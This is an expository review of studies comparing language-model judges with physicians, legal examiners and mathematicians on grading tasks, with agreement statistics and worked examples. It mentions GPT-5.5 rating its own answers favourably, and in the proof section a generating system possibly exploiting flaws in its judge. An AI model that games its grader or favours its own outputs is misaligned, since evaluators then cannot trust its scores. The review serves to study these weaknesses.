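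*JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japanese practice. Physicians marked one model response per consultation, and a panel settled their disagreements, producing 997 labels on which the study tested nine grader configurations. The graders' macro-F1 ranged from 0.795 for GPT-6.1-Sol to 0.851 for Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, with its reasoning mode turned off. Two physicians scored against each other, before the panel settled their disagreements, reached 0.756.

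All nine graders therefore appear to beat the physicians, but the graders were compared with the final labels, while the physicians were compared with one another before their disagreements were settled. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of the items they both marked. If the panel kept the labels they agreed on and sided with one physician in each dispute, the average physician matched the final labels about 88% of the time, more often than any grader. That comparison unfairly favors the physicians, because their own marks went into the final labels.

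The automated grader and the physicians scored much closer to each other in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a Chinese-language benchmark, Med Evidence Bench, and had three physicians who had not worked on the rubrics make 1,296 judgments on one model's responses. They scored the grader against the majority of the three, and each physician against the other two, with a fourth physician settling ties. The grader's macro-F1 was 0.930, and the physicians averaged 0.904.

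| Benchmark | Judge's F1 | Judge compared with | Physicians' F1 | Physicians compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.709 | individual physicians | 0.57–0.73 | one another |
| JHealthBench-L | 0.795–0.851 | labels settled by a panel | 0.756 | one another |
| Med Evidence Bench | 0.930 | majority of three | 0.904 | the other two, plus a tie-breaker |

Physicians agreed far more in Med Evidence Bench than in HealthBench. One likely reason is that each criterion covers a single checkable point, and those that state a medical claim link to a passage in a published source. Agreement was highest on clinical calculations, where the grader scored 0.968 and the physicians 0.962. It was lowest on whether a response had applied the evidence correctly to the patient, where the grader scored 0.848 and the physicians 0.801. The grader scored lower than the physicians only on detecting critical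 errors, with 0.906 against their 0.930. That difference is well within the margin of error, but a weaker judge is most serious for a developer in this category.

A grader can also agree with physicians on most criteria and still get total scores wrong. Hisada and colleagues added up the points for each response and measured how far the grader's total was from the physicians' total, on a scale where full marks are 1. GPT-6.1-Sol was off by 0.261 on average, while two physicians differed by 0.235, even though the model had the higher F1. This would happen if the grader's mistakes were all in the same direction, because they would add up in the total, whereas mistakes in both directions partly cancel.

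None of these checks tests whether the criteria are any good. One HealthBench conversation about chest pain came from Brazil, and its rubric, translated literally into Japanese, awarded nine points for naming the Brazilian emergency numbers. None of the 54 responses to the Japanese version met that criterion, but 48 did once the physicians changed the number to 119, Japan's emergency number. A perfectly accurate grader would have failed all 54 on the original criterion. The Japanese team also found mistakes in the original rubrics. One deducted eight points for correct first-aid instructions, and another both rewarded and penalized advice to stop the same medication.

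### Ranking whole answers

A judge comparing two whole answers without set criteria has to decide what matters, and needs enough medical knowledge to notice what is wrong or missing. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), specialists and frontier models compared the same pairs of answers in this way.

The 620 questions came from physicians using OpenEvidence, a clinical search and answer tool, during one week in June 2026. A typical question was whether semaglutide is linked to a particular eye disease. OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the questions. Then 149 US physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties, without knowing which system wrote each answer. They rated each pair on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness,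 using a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs on the same scale, without a rubric.

The specialists ranked OpenEvidence first and GPT-5.5 last on all five measures. The judges mostly agreed about first place but not about the rest. Feng and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of systems that a judge puts in the same order as the specialists minus the share it puts in the opposite order. Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for a random ranking. Four systems form six pairs, so each judge is compared with the specialists on 30 pairs across the five measures. The counts in the right-hand column are derived from the published averages, assuming no tied ranks.

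| Judge | Average Kendall's tau | Pairs in the specialists' order, of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 12 |
| Jury of models | −0.067 | 14 |

Thirty pairs is a small number, and some were nearly tied. On accuracy, the specialists preferred Gemini to Claude in 28.5% of comparisons, preferred Claude in 26.4%, and rated the two about equal in the rest. Ranking Claude above Gemini still lowered a judge's tau on accuracy by a third of a point.

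GPT-5.5's low score is harder to excuse, because the model rated its own answers much more favourably than the specialists did, especially on accuracy and clinical utility, even though the prompt did not identify them as its own. Some of this gap may reflect a bias towards shorter answers rather than towards its own. GPT-5.5's answers were the shorter of the pair 83% of the time, and the specialists marked them down for accuracy mainly in those comparisons. Either way, a developer using this judge to choose between models would see GPT-5.5 ranked above last place, where the specialists put it.

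Developers often combine several judges into a jury, hoping their errors will cancel out. Here the jury did no better than chance and worse than two of the individual judges. The specialists ranked OpenEvidence first on every measure, but the jury's tau was negative, so it must have ranked another system first on at least one. Feng and colleagues don't explain the failure. A plausible reason is that the judges overvalue the same kind of answer, in which case combining their votes would not cancel the error. The judges also gave more lopsided results than the specialists, so one judge with a strong bias could outweigh two with mild and mostly correct preferences.

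The judges' correlations ought to be compared with how closely two separate panels of specialists would match, but the study doesn't report that figure, so it is hard to say how well a second panel would have done. When two physicians rated the same pair, their ratings were within one point of each other 74% to 77% of the time, compared with 52% for random choices on a five-point scale. Weighted kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four of the measures and 0.09 on verifiability. The specialists' overall ranking is much steadier than any one rating because it averages over hundreds of comparisons.

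OpenEvidence also had a stake in the result. It helped plan the data collection, emailed the surveys and paid the physicians, though the researchers have no affiliation with the company and analysed the results without knowing which system was which. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians contacted completed the survey. About half of them had OpenEvidence accounts, but those without accounts also ranked it first. The language-model judges ran with minimal reasoning and a single short prompt, and better settings might have made them agree more closely with the specialists.

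### The same verdict for different reasons

So far, a judge has counted as right if its verdict matched the physician's. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) also compared the judges' explanations with the physicians'. They asked Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBioLLM (a medically trained version of Llama) and GPT-5 Mini whether answers to patients' questions were complete, meaning that they included everything the patient needed to stay safe.

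When the judge and the clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on what was missing in 24.6% of cases, partly agreed in 45.2%, and had no concerns in common in 30.2%. One patient asked about lifting weights during pregnancy. The clinician objected that the answer didn't warn against weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge objected that it didn't say when to stop exercising or mention conditions such as preeclampsia that make lifting unsafe. An agreement rate would count this case as a match because both called the answer incomplete. But if a developer used the judge's comments to revise the answer, the new version would have more warnings but not the one the clinician wanted.

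The verdicts were not good either. On MedExpert, a set of questions on prenatal care and young adults' mental health, the judges' AUC was between 0.49 and 0.56, where 0.5 is chance. On questions from HealthBench, it reached 0.66 at best. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all answers, so the judges saved them almost no work. Adding worked examples to the prompt made the judges flag more answers but hardly helped them tell complete answers from incomplete ones.

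These results probably overstate the problem for current judges, because the models are older or smaller than the frontier judges in the other 2026 studies. The "clinician" verdicts on HealthBench answers came from GPT-4.1, which applied the physicians' criteria. GPT-5 Mini, using labelled examples, decided whether two explanations matched. The results also lack a human baseline. Two clinicians who both find an answer incomplete may well name different gaps, and 24.6% is hard to interpret without knowing how often they do.

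But the study helps explain why judges look much better in rubric tests. When DeLucia and colleagues gave the same three models HealthBench's physician-written criteria, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. They set this result aside as circular, because the labels came from another model marking the same criteria. It still suggests that models mark a given list of criteria in much the same way. Writing the list takes a clinician, because it requires knowing what a safe answer must contain.

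### The pattern across clinical tasks

Reviews of the wider literature show a similar pattern. In 49 studies, Li, Akhtar and colleagues found agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured documentation tasks, 0.64 to 0.79 on partly structured ones and 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning. These ranges mix different statistics, so the exact gaps mean little, but the order fits the idea that judges do best when someone has already spelled out what to check.

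The larger review by Li and colleagues, which reports the statistics separately, found a median agreement rate of 0.83, a median kappa of 0.78 and a median correlation of 0.69, each based on 10 to 13 studies. Agreement was 89% for fact-checking short hospital narratives one claim at a time and 73% for judging mental-health counselling. However, tightly defined tasks did not always produce high agreement. The lowest rate, 66%, came from one in which GPT-5.2 had to decide how closely a biomedical term matched a database entry, evidently because the model could not make the distinction.

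Many of the studies had very little expert input. In the smaller review, 13 of the 49 studies used no human evaluators, and the others used a median of three. A healthcare developer who adopts a published judge will often be relying on the opinions of two or three people. Only 13 of the 49 studies tested their judge for any kind of bias, and just one looked at bias by race, gender or social class.

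### Two readings of "as good as a second doctor"

Someone who would accept one physician's grade for each answer can reasonably use a judge that agrees with physicians equally well. Inconsistency among physicians does not fully explain why the judge does as well as they do. If it did, the judge should fall behind when physicians are more consistent, but in Med Evidence Bench the physicians' macro-F1 rose to 0.904 and the judge's score remained comparable.

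A judge and a physician can have identical agreement rates on single answers and still differ greatly in how reliably they compare models, because they make different kinds of mistakes. In HealthBench, very little of the variation came from some physicians being stricter than others. Their disagreements were scattered across cases and largely average out, whereas GPT-5.5's preference for its own answers does not.

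Li, Akhtar and colleagues warn that a judge and the model it grades may have learned from similar data and have the same gaps in their knowledge. Of the 49 studies they reviewed, 27 used only GPT models as judges. If a judge never noticed that an answer had missed a certain drug interaction, and such answers made up 1% of the sample, its agreement rate with physicians would fall by at most one point. Nobody would notice that drop when physicians themselves disagree on 22.5% of cases. Average agreement can also mislead. In a study that Li and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 with human annotators when checking ordinary medical concepts, but 0.24 when the researchers had altered the concepts.

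The evidence that language-model judges are reliable is strongest when physicians have written specific, checkable criteria and the judge only has to apply them. It is weak when the judge must decide for itself which of two good answers is better, or what a safe answer should have included. A developer can test a particular judge by having at least three physicians label a sample and comparing the judge's labels with theirs on the cases where they all agree. Physicians' inconsistency explains few of the judge's errors on those cases. Sorting the errors by the model that wrote the answer and by the type of medical mistake would show whether the judge favours certain models or misses certain kinds of mistake, which a single agreement rate does not show.

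## Agreement with lawyers and legal examiners

Legal examiners give most of their marks for reasoning. A candidate can reach the right result and still fail by relying on the wrong provision or omitting the decisive one, and examiners differ over how heavily to penalize this. Few studies compare model judges with lawyers, and those that do are small. One uses three rulings and another uses fifteen essay answers. The studies' results range from close agreement to near-total failure.

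### Three rulings and two sets of marks

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. In the written part of its entrance exam, lawyers have two hours to draft a ruling on a set case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, draft rulings for the 2025 exam. The models could search statutes and past rulings, which human candidates could not. The official examining committee marked the drafts, and so did GPT-4o, using criteria taken from the committee's own. GPT-4o also had the official analysis of the case and a prompt instructing it to be as critical as a senior judge.

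| Draft (committee / GPT-4o) | Legal provisions, of 30 | Factual analysis, of 30 | Language, of 10 | Total, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 / 28 | 5 / 27 | 7 / 8 | 37 / 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 / 28 | 8 / 27 | 7 / 8 | 30 / 90 |
| Bielik | 0 / 28 | 4 / 25 | 3 / 8 | 8 / 85 |

The pass mark was 50, so the committee failed all three drafts and GPT-4o passed them all comfortably. The committee would also have disqualified each draft for fundamental errors, whatever its score. It objected that GPT-4.1's draft invented a legal problem and filled its reasoning with unrelated rulings. Claude's draft cited articles that don't exist and contradicted itself. Bielik's draft dated the ruling before the appeal and didn't interpret the law.

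GPT-4o could have caught some of the faults the committee found simply by comparing the drafts with the official analysis. For example, the analysis stated who should pay the costs of the proceedings and how much, and the committee faulted the handling of costs in all three drafts.

GPT-4o was also most lenient with the worst draft. Its marks exceeded the committee's by 51 points for GPT-4.1's draft, 60 for Claude's and 77 for Bielik's. The committee's marks spanned 29 points, while GPT-4o's spanned only 5 and reversed the order of the top two drafts. Subtracting a fixed number of points from GPT-4o's marks would therefore not reproduce the committee's.

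Fluent writing may explain part of the gap. The committee members admitted that the drafts looked legally sound at first glance, and that GPT-4.1's in particular resembled a real ruling. But GPT-4o gave 85 to Bielik's draft, which was so terse that the committee called it incomprehensible.

This evidence comes from one case, three drafts and one judge model from 2024, and a current model might well do better. The committee also knew that AI had written the drafts, which may have made it harsher. Its members said the drafts were too poor for this to matter, and prejudice would hardly explain the non-existent articles in them.

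### One missing section

Newer judges came much closer to the examiners in a study of the Thai bar exam. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, had 42 law students and legal practitioners and eight models answer three essay questions on company and partnership law. The three examiners who had written the questions each graded 15 of the answers, as did Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro. All six graders used the same question, official answer and grading regulation.

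The study measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does but works for any number of graders. Alpha was 0.77 among the three judges and 0.36 among the examiners. Three answers to one question caused almost all of the difference. Without them, alpha was 0.79 for the judges and 0.73 for the examiners.

In that question, a company replaces its directors and registers the change, but the Royal Gazette has not yet published it. Two former directors then order 20 refrigerators in the company's name and keep them. The seller wants the company to pay, and the official answer is that it must. Under Section 1023 of the Civil and Commercial Code, the company could normally rely on the registered change and argue that the former directors had no authority. Section 1023/1 removes that defence if the other party acted in good faith, as the seller did.

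One candidate concluded that the company must pay, because without publication nobody could assume that the seller knew of the change. This is close to the good-faith point, but the candidate never cites Section 1023/1. The regulation gives a correct conclusion 0–1 marks if the reasoning is "unusable", 5–6 if it is "acceptable" and 7–8 if it is "good", but doesn't specify which range applies when the decisive section is missing. Examiner A gave the answer 1, B gave 7 and C gave 8. The judges all identified the omission, called the reasoning acceptable and gave 5.5 or 6.

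| Answer | A | B | C | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer above | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second disputed answer | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third disputed answer | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Average of the other twelve | 5.5 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 6.3 |

Akarajaradwong and colleagues regard both readings of the regulation as legitimate. If the missing section makes the reasoning unusable, the answer deserves 1, and if it is only a flaw in good reasoning, the answer deserves 7 or 8. But the omission doesn't fully explain examiner A's mark. Section 1023/1 is relevant only to the first half of the question, which carries five of the ten marks. The candidate also reached the right conclusion in the second half, about a contract that the new directors signed, so A must have given almost nothing for that half either. A gave no reason for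 this in the comment.

A was not harsh on every answer. On four of the strongest answers, A's mark equalled or exceeded those of both colleagues, so adding a constant to all of A's marks would make the marks for good answers too high and leave those for the disputed answers too low. One examiner's severity towards one kind of flaw accounts for most of the disagreement here, whereas differences in strictness between physicians explained very little of the variation in HealthBench.

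Another 23 models graded the same 15 answers. Of all 26 judges, 22 averaged at least 5 on the disputed answers. Only GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, averaged below 3, though it gave one of them 5.5. Whether the judges are wrong to agree with B and C depends on how many Thai examiners would mark as A did, and a panel of three is too small to establish that.

Using the judges' marks does little harm when only average scores matter. The three examiners averaged 5.3 on the answer described above, and the three main judges averaged 5.7. But a candidate would learn little from a 5.5 about how an examiner would grade that answer, because each examiner gave it either 1 or at least 7.

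Akarajaradwong and colleagues warn that developers who choose the judge that best matches a panel's average will filter out any judge that marks like A. The concern is reasonable, but such filtering can't explain their own result, since they did not choose the 26 models for agreeing with anyone.

### Similar marks for different reasons

The judges' written justifications look less reliable than their marks. On the first disputed answer, all three judges and examiner A credited the candidate with citing Section 1023, but the printed English translation of the answer cites only Section 66, on the company's purposes. Unless the translation dropped a citation, all four were mistaken. On the second, Claude credited the candidate with relying on Section 1023/1, while Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro noted that the answer did not cite it explicitly.

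Another answer concerned a partner who bought chicken for a grilled-chicken business over the other two partners' objections. Examiners B and C decided that the candidate was wrong about who must pay the supplier, but gave 4 and 3 for good reasoning. All three judges decided that the conclusion matched the official answer, but Claude and Gemini gave 4 because the reasoning was weak. Claude, Gemini and examiner B therefore gave the same mark while disagreeing about whether the candidate's conclusion was right.

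Some smaller judges failed in simpler ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5. GPT-5.4 Mini gave the disputed answers 7.5 or 8, higher than most of the examiners' marks, because it rewarded the correct conclusion and largely ignored the reasoning.

Eight of the 26 judges had also sat the exam, so their exam marks can be compared with their grading. The three with the highest marks also matched the examiners best, when each judge's correlations with the three examiners are averaged. Claude 4.6 Opus reached 0.68, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.64 and GPT-5.4 Pro 0.57, while the other five ranged from 0.27 to 0.55. With eight models and 15 answers, this only suggests that better candidates make better graders. The study concludes that good candidates don't make good graders, but it bases this on the weaker candidates' tendency to side more strongly with B and C against A, which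 is not the same as grading well.

### Comparing an answer with an official reply

The highest agreement in a legal study comes from a much narrower task. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) collected 876 questions that people had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency, and the agency's replies. GPT-4o received a question, the official reply and a model's answer, and marked the answer correct or incorrect. To check GPT-4o's marking, two of the researchers rated answers that GPT-4o itself had written. The paper doesn't report how many answers they rated.

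| | Raters: correct | Raters: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge, GPT-4o, agreed with the raters on 88.3% of answers, which works out to a kappa of about 0.74. The kappa between the two raters was 0.88. GPT-4o rejected 15% of the answers that the raters accepted and accepted 3% of those they rejected. Its verdicts would therefore give an accuracy of 62%, compared with 72% from the raters. Many of the wrong rejections occurred when the official reply was short and the answer was more detailed.

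This result is weak evidence about legal judgment, because the agency had already done the legal work. One person asked whether an open-air corridor counts towards the floor area used to decide if a storey is "windowless", a status that can require equipment such as sprinklers. The fire-safety decree defines a windowless storey but refers to a decree under the Building Act for the method of measuring area, which uses the centrelines of the walls. A lawyer has to find that reference, but someone who has the official reply only needs to check whether the answer reaches the same conclusion. Chae and colleagues say the raters could do this without specialised legal expertise.

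The 88% shows that GPT-4o can usually tell whether an answer matches a given reply. The test could not show whether GPT-4o would notice a mistake in the reply or accept another interpretation that a court might also accept.

The Polish study also gave GPT-4o the official answer, but there GPT-4o was far too lenient. A likely reason is that most of the marks depended on how a draft applied the law, while the official analysis mainly listed the right conclusions. The committee gave Claude's draft 30 out of 100 because it misapplied provisions, though it found that the draft had largely reached the correct outcome. A judge that only compared outcomes would have missed those errors and approved the draft.

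Reference labels in law can also contain legal errors. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) checked an earlier dataset of European Court of Human Rights decisions in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*. Its training set had 3,549 cases labelled as finding no violation of human rights, but the court had found no violation in only 652 of them. Most of the others were inadmissible, meaning that the court never decided whether a violation had occurred. A language-model judge that followed those labels perfectly would be wrong about the law in most of the cases marked "no violation".

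### When the experts themselves disagree

Some legal questions have no official answer to compare with. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) had language models play the parties and the mediator in real Chinese civil disputes. Language-model judges then rated how satisfied each party was, how far the parties had reached consensus and how likely they were to end up in court. Three legal experts scored the same 50 cases on each measure.

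On satisfaction, the average kappa between two experts was 0.34. The best of three judges, DeepSeek-V3, had a kappa of 0.36 with the experts' majority vote. Comparing the judge with a majority vote raises its kappa, so the two figures are not directly comparable. As a rough correction, the last column of the table estimates the kappa a fourth expert would have had with the majority. The estimate assumes that each case has two possible answers, that each is right equally often, and that all experts err at random and at the same rate.

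| Rating | Two experts | Three judges, with the majority | Fourth expert, with the majority (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.34 | 0.23–0.36 | 0.46 |
| Consensus | 0.53 | 0.52–0.54 | 0.65 |
| Litigation risk | 0.61 | 0.67–0.70 | 0.73 |

On this estimate, the judges did somewhat worse than another expert on all three ratings. The gaps could easily be due to chance, especially for litigation risk, because there were only 50 cases and the estimate simplifies a five-level scale to two levels. Still, the published figures don't establish that the judges had reached expert level.

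As with the physicians, what a judge's kappa means depends on why the experts disagree. If they disagree because of careless mistakes, the highest kappa a judge could reach under the same model is about 0.78. But the experts were guessing at the feelings of a party played by a language model, so there may be no right answer. In that case, the kappa measures how well the judge predicts this group's opinions. A developer could use such a judge to study typical reactions, but would have little reason to treat its verdict on a single case as correct.

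The judges also agreed with one another much more than with the experts. On consensus, kappa between pairs of judges was 0.82 to 0.91, but no judge's kappa with the experts exceeded 0.54. The judges evidently apply a similar standard for consensus, which differs from the experts' standard.

Namazov and colleagues faced a similar problem when they asked whether model judges could replace lawyers in assessing explanations of human-rights decisions. One expert highlighted the facts that supported a finding of violation in ten cases, and two automatic methods did the same. A second expert then assessed all 30 sets of highlights, and those assessments were the standard for three model judges. Because one person set the standard, a low kappa could mean that a model misunderstood human-rights law or merely that it disagreed with that lawyer. Four legal experts had to label twelve pilot decisions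 over several rounds, meeting to resolve their disagreements, before they had a usable definition of "supports".

### Which law applies, and what an omission costs

Correct legal answers vary by country more than medical ones do, and they can become outdated when the law changes. South Korea split its fire-safety code into two new codes in 2022, and Chae and colleagues report that GPT-4o often gave standards from the old one. If a judge has the same outdated knowledge and no current text to consult, it may accept those answers. In the Polish study, the search system sometimes retrieved provisions from the wrong statute because the wording was similar. The agreement figures above all come from Thailand, Poland, South Korea and China, so they are weak evidence about how a judge would grade, say, an English contract dispute.

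A program with access to the current statutes can check whether a cited article exists and is in force, without a model judge. This check would have exposed some of the errors in the Polish drafts. Models can also extract procedural facts reliably. On 101 real Polish cases, Karp and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 identified details such as filing dates, fees and the number of parties with about 98% accuracy. It is harder to judge whether a provision governs the dispute, and the committee and GPT-4o differed most on this point.

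Examiners can agree before grading on how much an omission should lower the mark. The Thai examiners held no practice session to align their marking, because the researchers wanted to observe ordinary disagreement. Such a session might have brought A closer to B and C. A developer could have several examiners mark a few trial answers that each lack a decisive provision, then write the agreed penalty into the rubric. If the examiners can't agree, reporting the judge's agreement with each of them separately will show whose standard the judge follows.

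## Agreement with mathematicians on proofs

Mathematicians, like legal examiners, grade the reasoning as well as the result, but their standard is stricter because each step of a proof either follows from the earlier ones or doesn't. A program that compares final answers can't apply this standard, and model judges apply it unevenly.

### A right answer with a wrong proof

Models can now easily check a final answer against a known one. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the final answers of 800 olympiad solutions this way and gave the same verdict as human graders on 791.

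A solution can reach the right answer without proving it. One problem asks for every strictly increasing function g that takes every real value and satisfies g(g(x)) = g(x) + 20x. OpenAI's o3 tried functions of the form ax + b, found that g(x) = 5x works, and declared it the only solution. The answer is correct, but o3 had ruled out only other functions of that form. An answer checker would accept the solution, while an olympiad grader would give it few points or none.

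Correct answers with invalid proofs are common enough to change how models compare. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) found that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered about the same number of problems in a set of contest problems. Also requiring a valid proof lowered o3's score by almost 30%, but Gemini's by only 8%.

A single bad step can also invalidate an otherwise sound proof. Luong and colleagues give the example of a model that had to prove an inequality about four positive numbers, assuming that 2(x + y + z + t) ≥ xyzt. The model correctly showed that 2(x + y + z + t) is at least 8 times the fourth root of xyzt. It then concluded that 8 times the fourth root is at least xyzt. This doesn't follow, because knowing that one quantity is at least as large as two others doesn't show which of those two is larger. With x = 100 and the other numbers equal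 to 1, the assumption holds, since 206 ≥ 100, but 8 times the fourth root is only about 25, which is less than 100. The human grader gave the proof 0 out of 7, while the model judge checked the same step and approved it.

### The olympiad scale

Olympiad graders mark each problem from 0 to 7. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) describes the marks to its judge roughly as follows.

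| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No progress |
| 1 | A trace of understanding |
| 2 | Minor progress |
| 3 | Partial progress |
| 4 | Substantial progress |
| 5 | One small flaw |
| 6 | Negligible issues |
| 7 | Perfect |

Graders usually work from a marking scheme written for the problem. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) includes one for a polynomial problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). It gives 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case and 2 points for each of three later steps. A proof that stops after the first of those three steps can earn at most 3 points, and one with a flaw in the final lemma at most 5, so the points lost to an error depend on where it occurs.

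According to Luong and colleagues, most contest solutions score either 0–2 or 5–7. A judge can therefore appear accurate by separating solved problems from unsolved ones, even if it is poor at assigning the marks in between.

### Accepting or rejecting a proof

The Open Proof Corpus, the largest of these expert-graded collections, labels each proof correct or incorrect. Its thirteen graders had all competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the final stages of selection for it. They marked 5,062 proofs that six models had written for 1,010 problems. About a tenth of the proofs had two independent graders, who agreed on 90.4% of them. Most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error, not because they applied different standards. If graders make these mistakes independently, each is wrong about 5% of the time.

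Dekoninck and colleagues then tested judges on 292 of the proofs, of which 36% were correct. GPT-5 agreed with the human label 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% when they took the majority verdict from five gradings of each proof. If GPT-5's errors are unrelated to the errors in the human labels, correcting for the label errors raises the accuracy of its single verdicts to about 94%, nearly as high as a human grader's. The margin of error is about 3.5 points, and the human figure comes from a different sample of proofs. Weaker models did far worse. GPT-4.1 agreed with the human label 61.4% of the time, less than the 64% it would have reached by rejecting every proof.

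Results were less favourable for university mathematics. For *QEDBench*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) collected 272 problems from ten subjects at upper-undergraduate and early-graduate level, and had five models write proofs. Forty-eight experts with doctoral-level training spent over 1,000 hours marking the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1. Two experts marked each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9. The table compares three of the seven model judges with the experts. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the others.

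| Grader | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs accepted | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate is the closest to the experts', but only because the flawed proofs it passes partly offset the correct proofs it fails. GPT-5.2 Pro makes fewer errors of both kinds, so it is the better judge of a single proof, but about one in six of the proofs it passed was flawed.

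These figures imply that GPT-5.2 Pro agreed with the experts on about 82% of proofs, a lower rate than the older GPT-5's on contest problems. One likely reason is the large number of near misses. Gonzalez and colleagues report that many proofs in analysis were well organized but contained a fatal gap, such as confusing pointwise with uniform convergence. A score of 0.75 counts as a failure in their test, so a judge that misses one such gap gets the verdict wrong.

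### Giving partial credit

Grading the quality of a flawed proof is harder for judges. Luong and colleagues built IMO-GradingBench from 1,000 human-graded solutions, divided about equally among four grades: correct, almost correct, partial and incorrect. The judges were given only the problem and the solution. The best judge, o3, matched the human grade 54.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

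The same researchers report that another judge, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and given a reference solution and marking guidelines, produced marks that had a correlation of 0.93 with human graders' marks on a set of hard problems. The correlation compares each model's average mark over 30 problems, so errors on individual proofs largely cancel. Across 170 internal versions of Google's system, the correlation fell to 0.87. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026), which describes a low-cost method of generating competition proofs, uses this judge for most of its scores but treats human grading as the gold standard. It suggests that a gap between the judge's marks and human marks may mean the system is exploiting flaws in the judge.

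Mahdavi and colleagues measured separately how much a reference solution and a marking scheme help. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade contest solutions from the website MathArena, which publishes human marks for models' answers, and 90 of Gemini's own solutions to problems shortlisted for the IMO. When Gemini saw only the problem and the solution, its quadratic weighted kappa with the human marks was 0.36 on the MathArena solutions and 0.43 on its own. It almost never gave a mark below 3, so even worthless attempts received partial credit. On the MathArena solutions, it came within one point of the human mark 32% of the time, while giving every solution the most common mark would have done so 56% of the time.

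They then had Gemini write a marking scheme before grading. The model sorted known solutions by approach, chose the group most like the proof in question, broke that approach into its main ideas and divided the seven points among them. It then graded the proof against this scheme. Kappa rose to 0.67 and 0.70, and two refined versions reached 0.71 to 0.73. With a reference solution but no marking scheme, kappa was only 0.42 and 0.55. Averaging several runs of the simple grader didn't consistently help, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement.

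Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern in 435 proofs that five experts had marked. The table shows how far two judges' marks were, on average, from the experts'. The figures in brackets are the average number of points by which each judge marked too high or too low.

| Judge sees the proof and | o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| the problem only | 1.68 (+0.92) | 2.84 (+2.58) |
| a reference solution | 1.33 (+0.48) | 2.74 (+2.45) |
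| a marking scheme | 1.07 (−0.38) | 1.30 (+0.42) |
| both | 0.96 (−0.01) | 1.36 (+0.73) |

The marking scheme removed most of the leniency, while a reference solution alone barely helped DeepSeek-R1. Ma and colleagues' final grader, ProofGrader, uses both the marking scheme and a reference solution, combines the results of several runs, and is off by 0.93 points on average. When it picked the best of 16 proofs for each problem, its choices averaged 4.14 points, compared with 4.62 for choices based on the experts' marks.

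Part of this agreement comes from the design of the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes from the reference solutions, and the experts graded with the same schemes. The experts considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable. Developers shouldn't expect the same benefit from a scheme their own experts would reject.

The Open Proof Corpus, in contrast, found that a reference solution made almost no difference. GPT-5's accuracy went from 89.3% to 89.0%, and the largest gain, for a small model, was 4.7 points. The results probably differ because of the task. A judge can reject a proof after finding one fatal error, but to give it 3 points instead of 1, the judge has to identify which steps a full proof requires. Mahdavi and colleagues found that their simple grader separated complete proofs from incomplete ones well, and that the reference and marking scheme mainly helped it grade the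 incomplete ones.

Changing the content of a rubric may matter less than having one. When Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter rubric that penalized advanced theorems used without derivation, its correlation with the experts slipped from 0.69 to 0.67. The rule might have raised agreement, because the experts often deducted points when a model used an advanced theorem to skip a core derivation, even though their own instructions didn't include the rule. Gonzalez and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 Pro largely ignored it.

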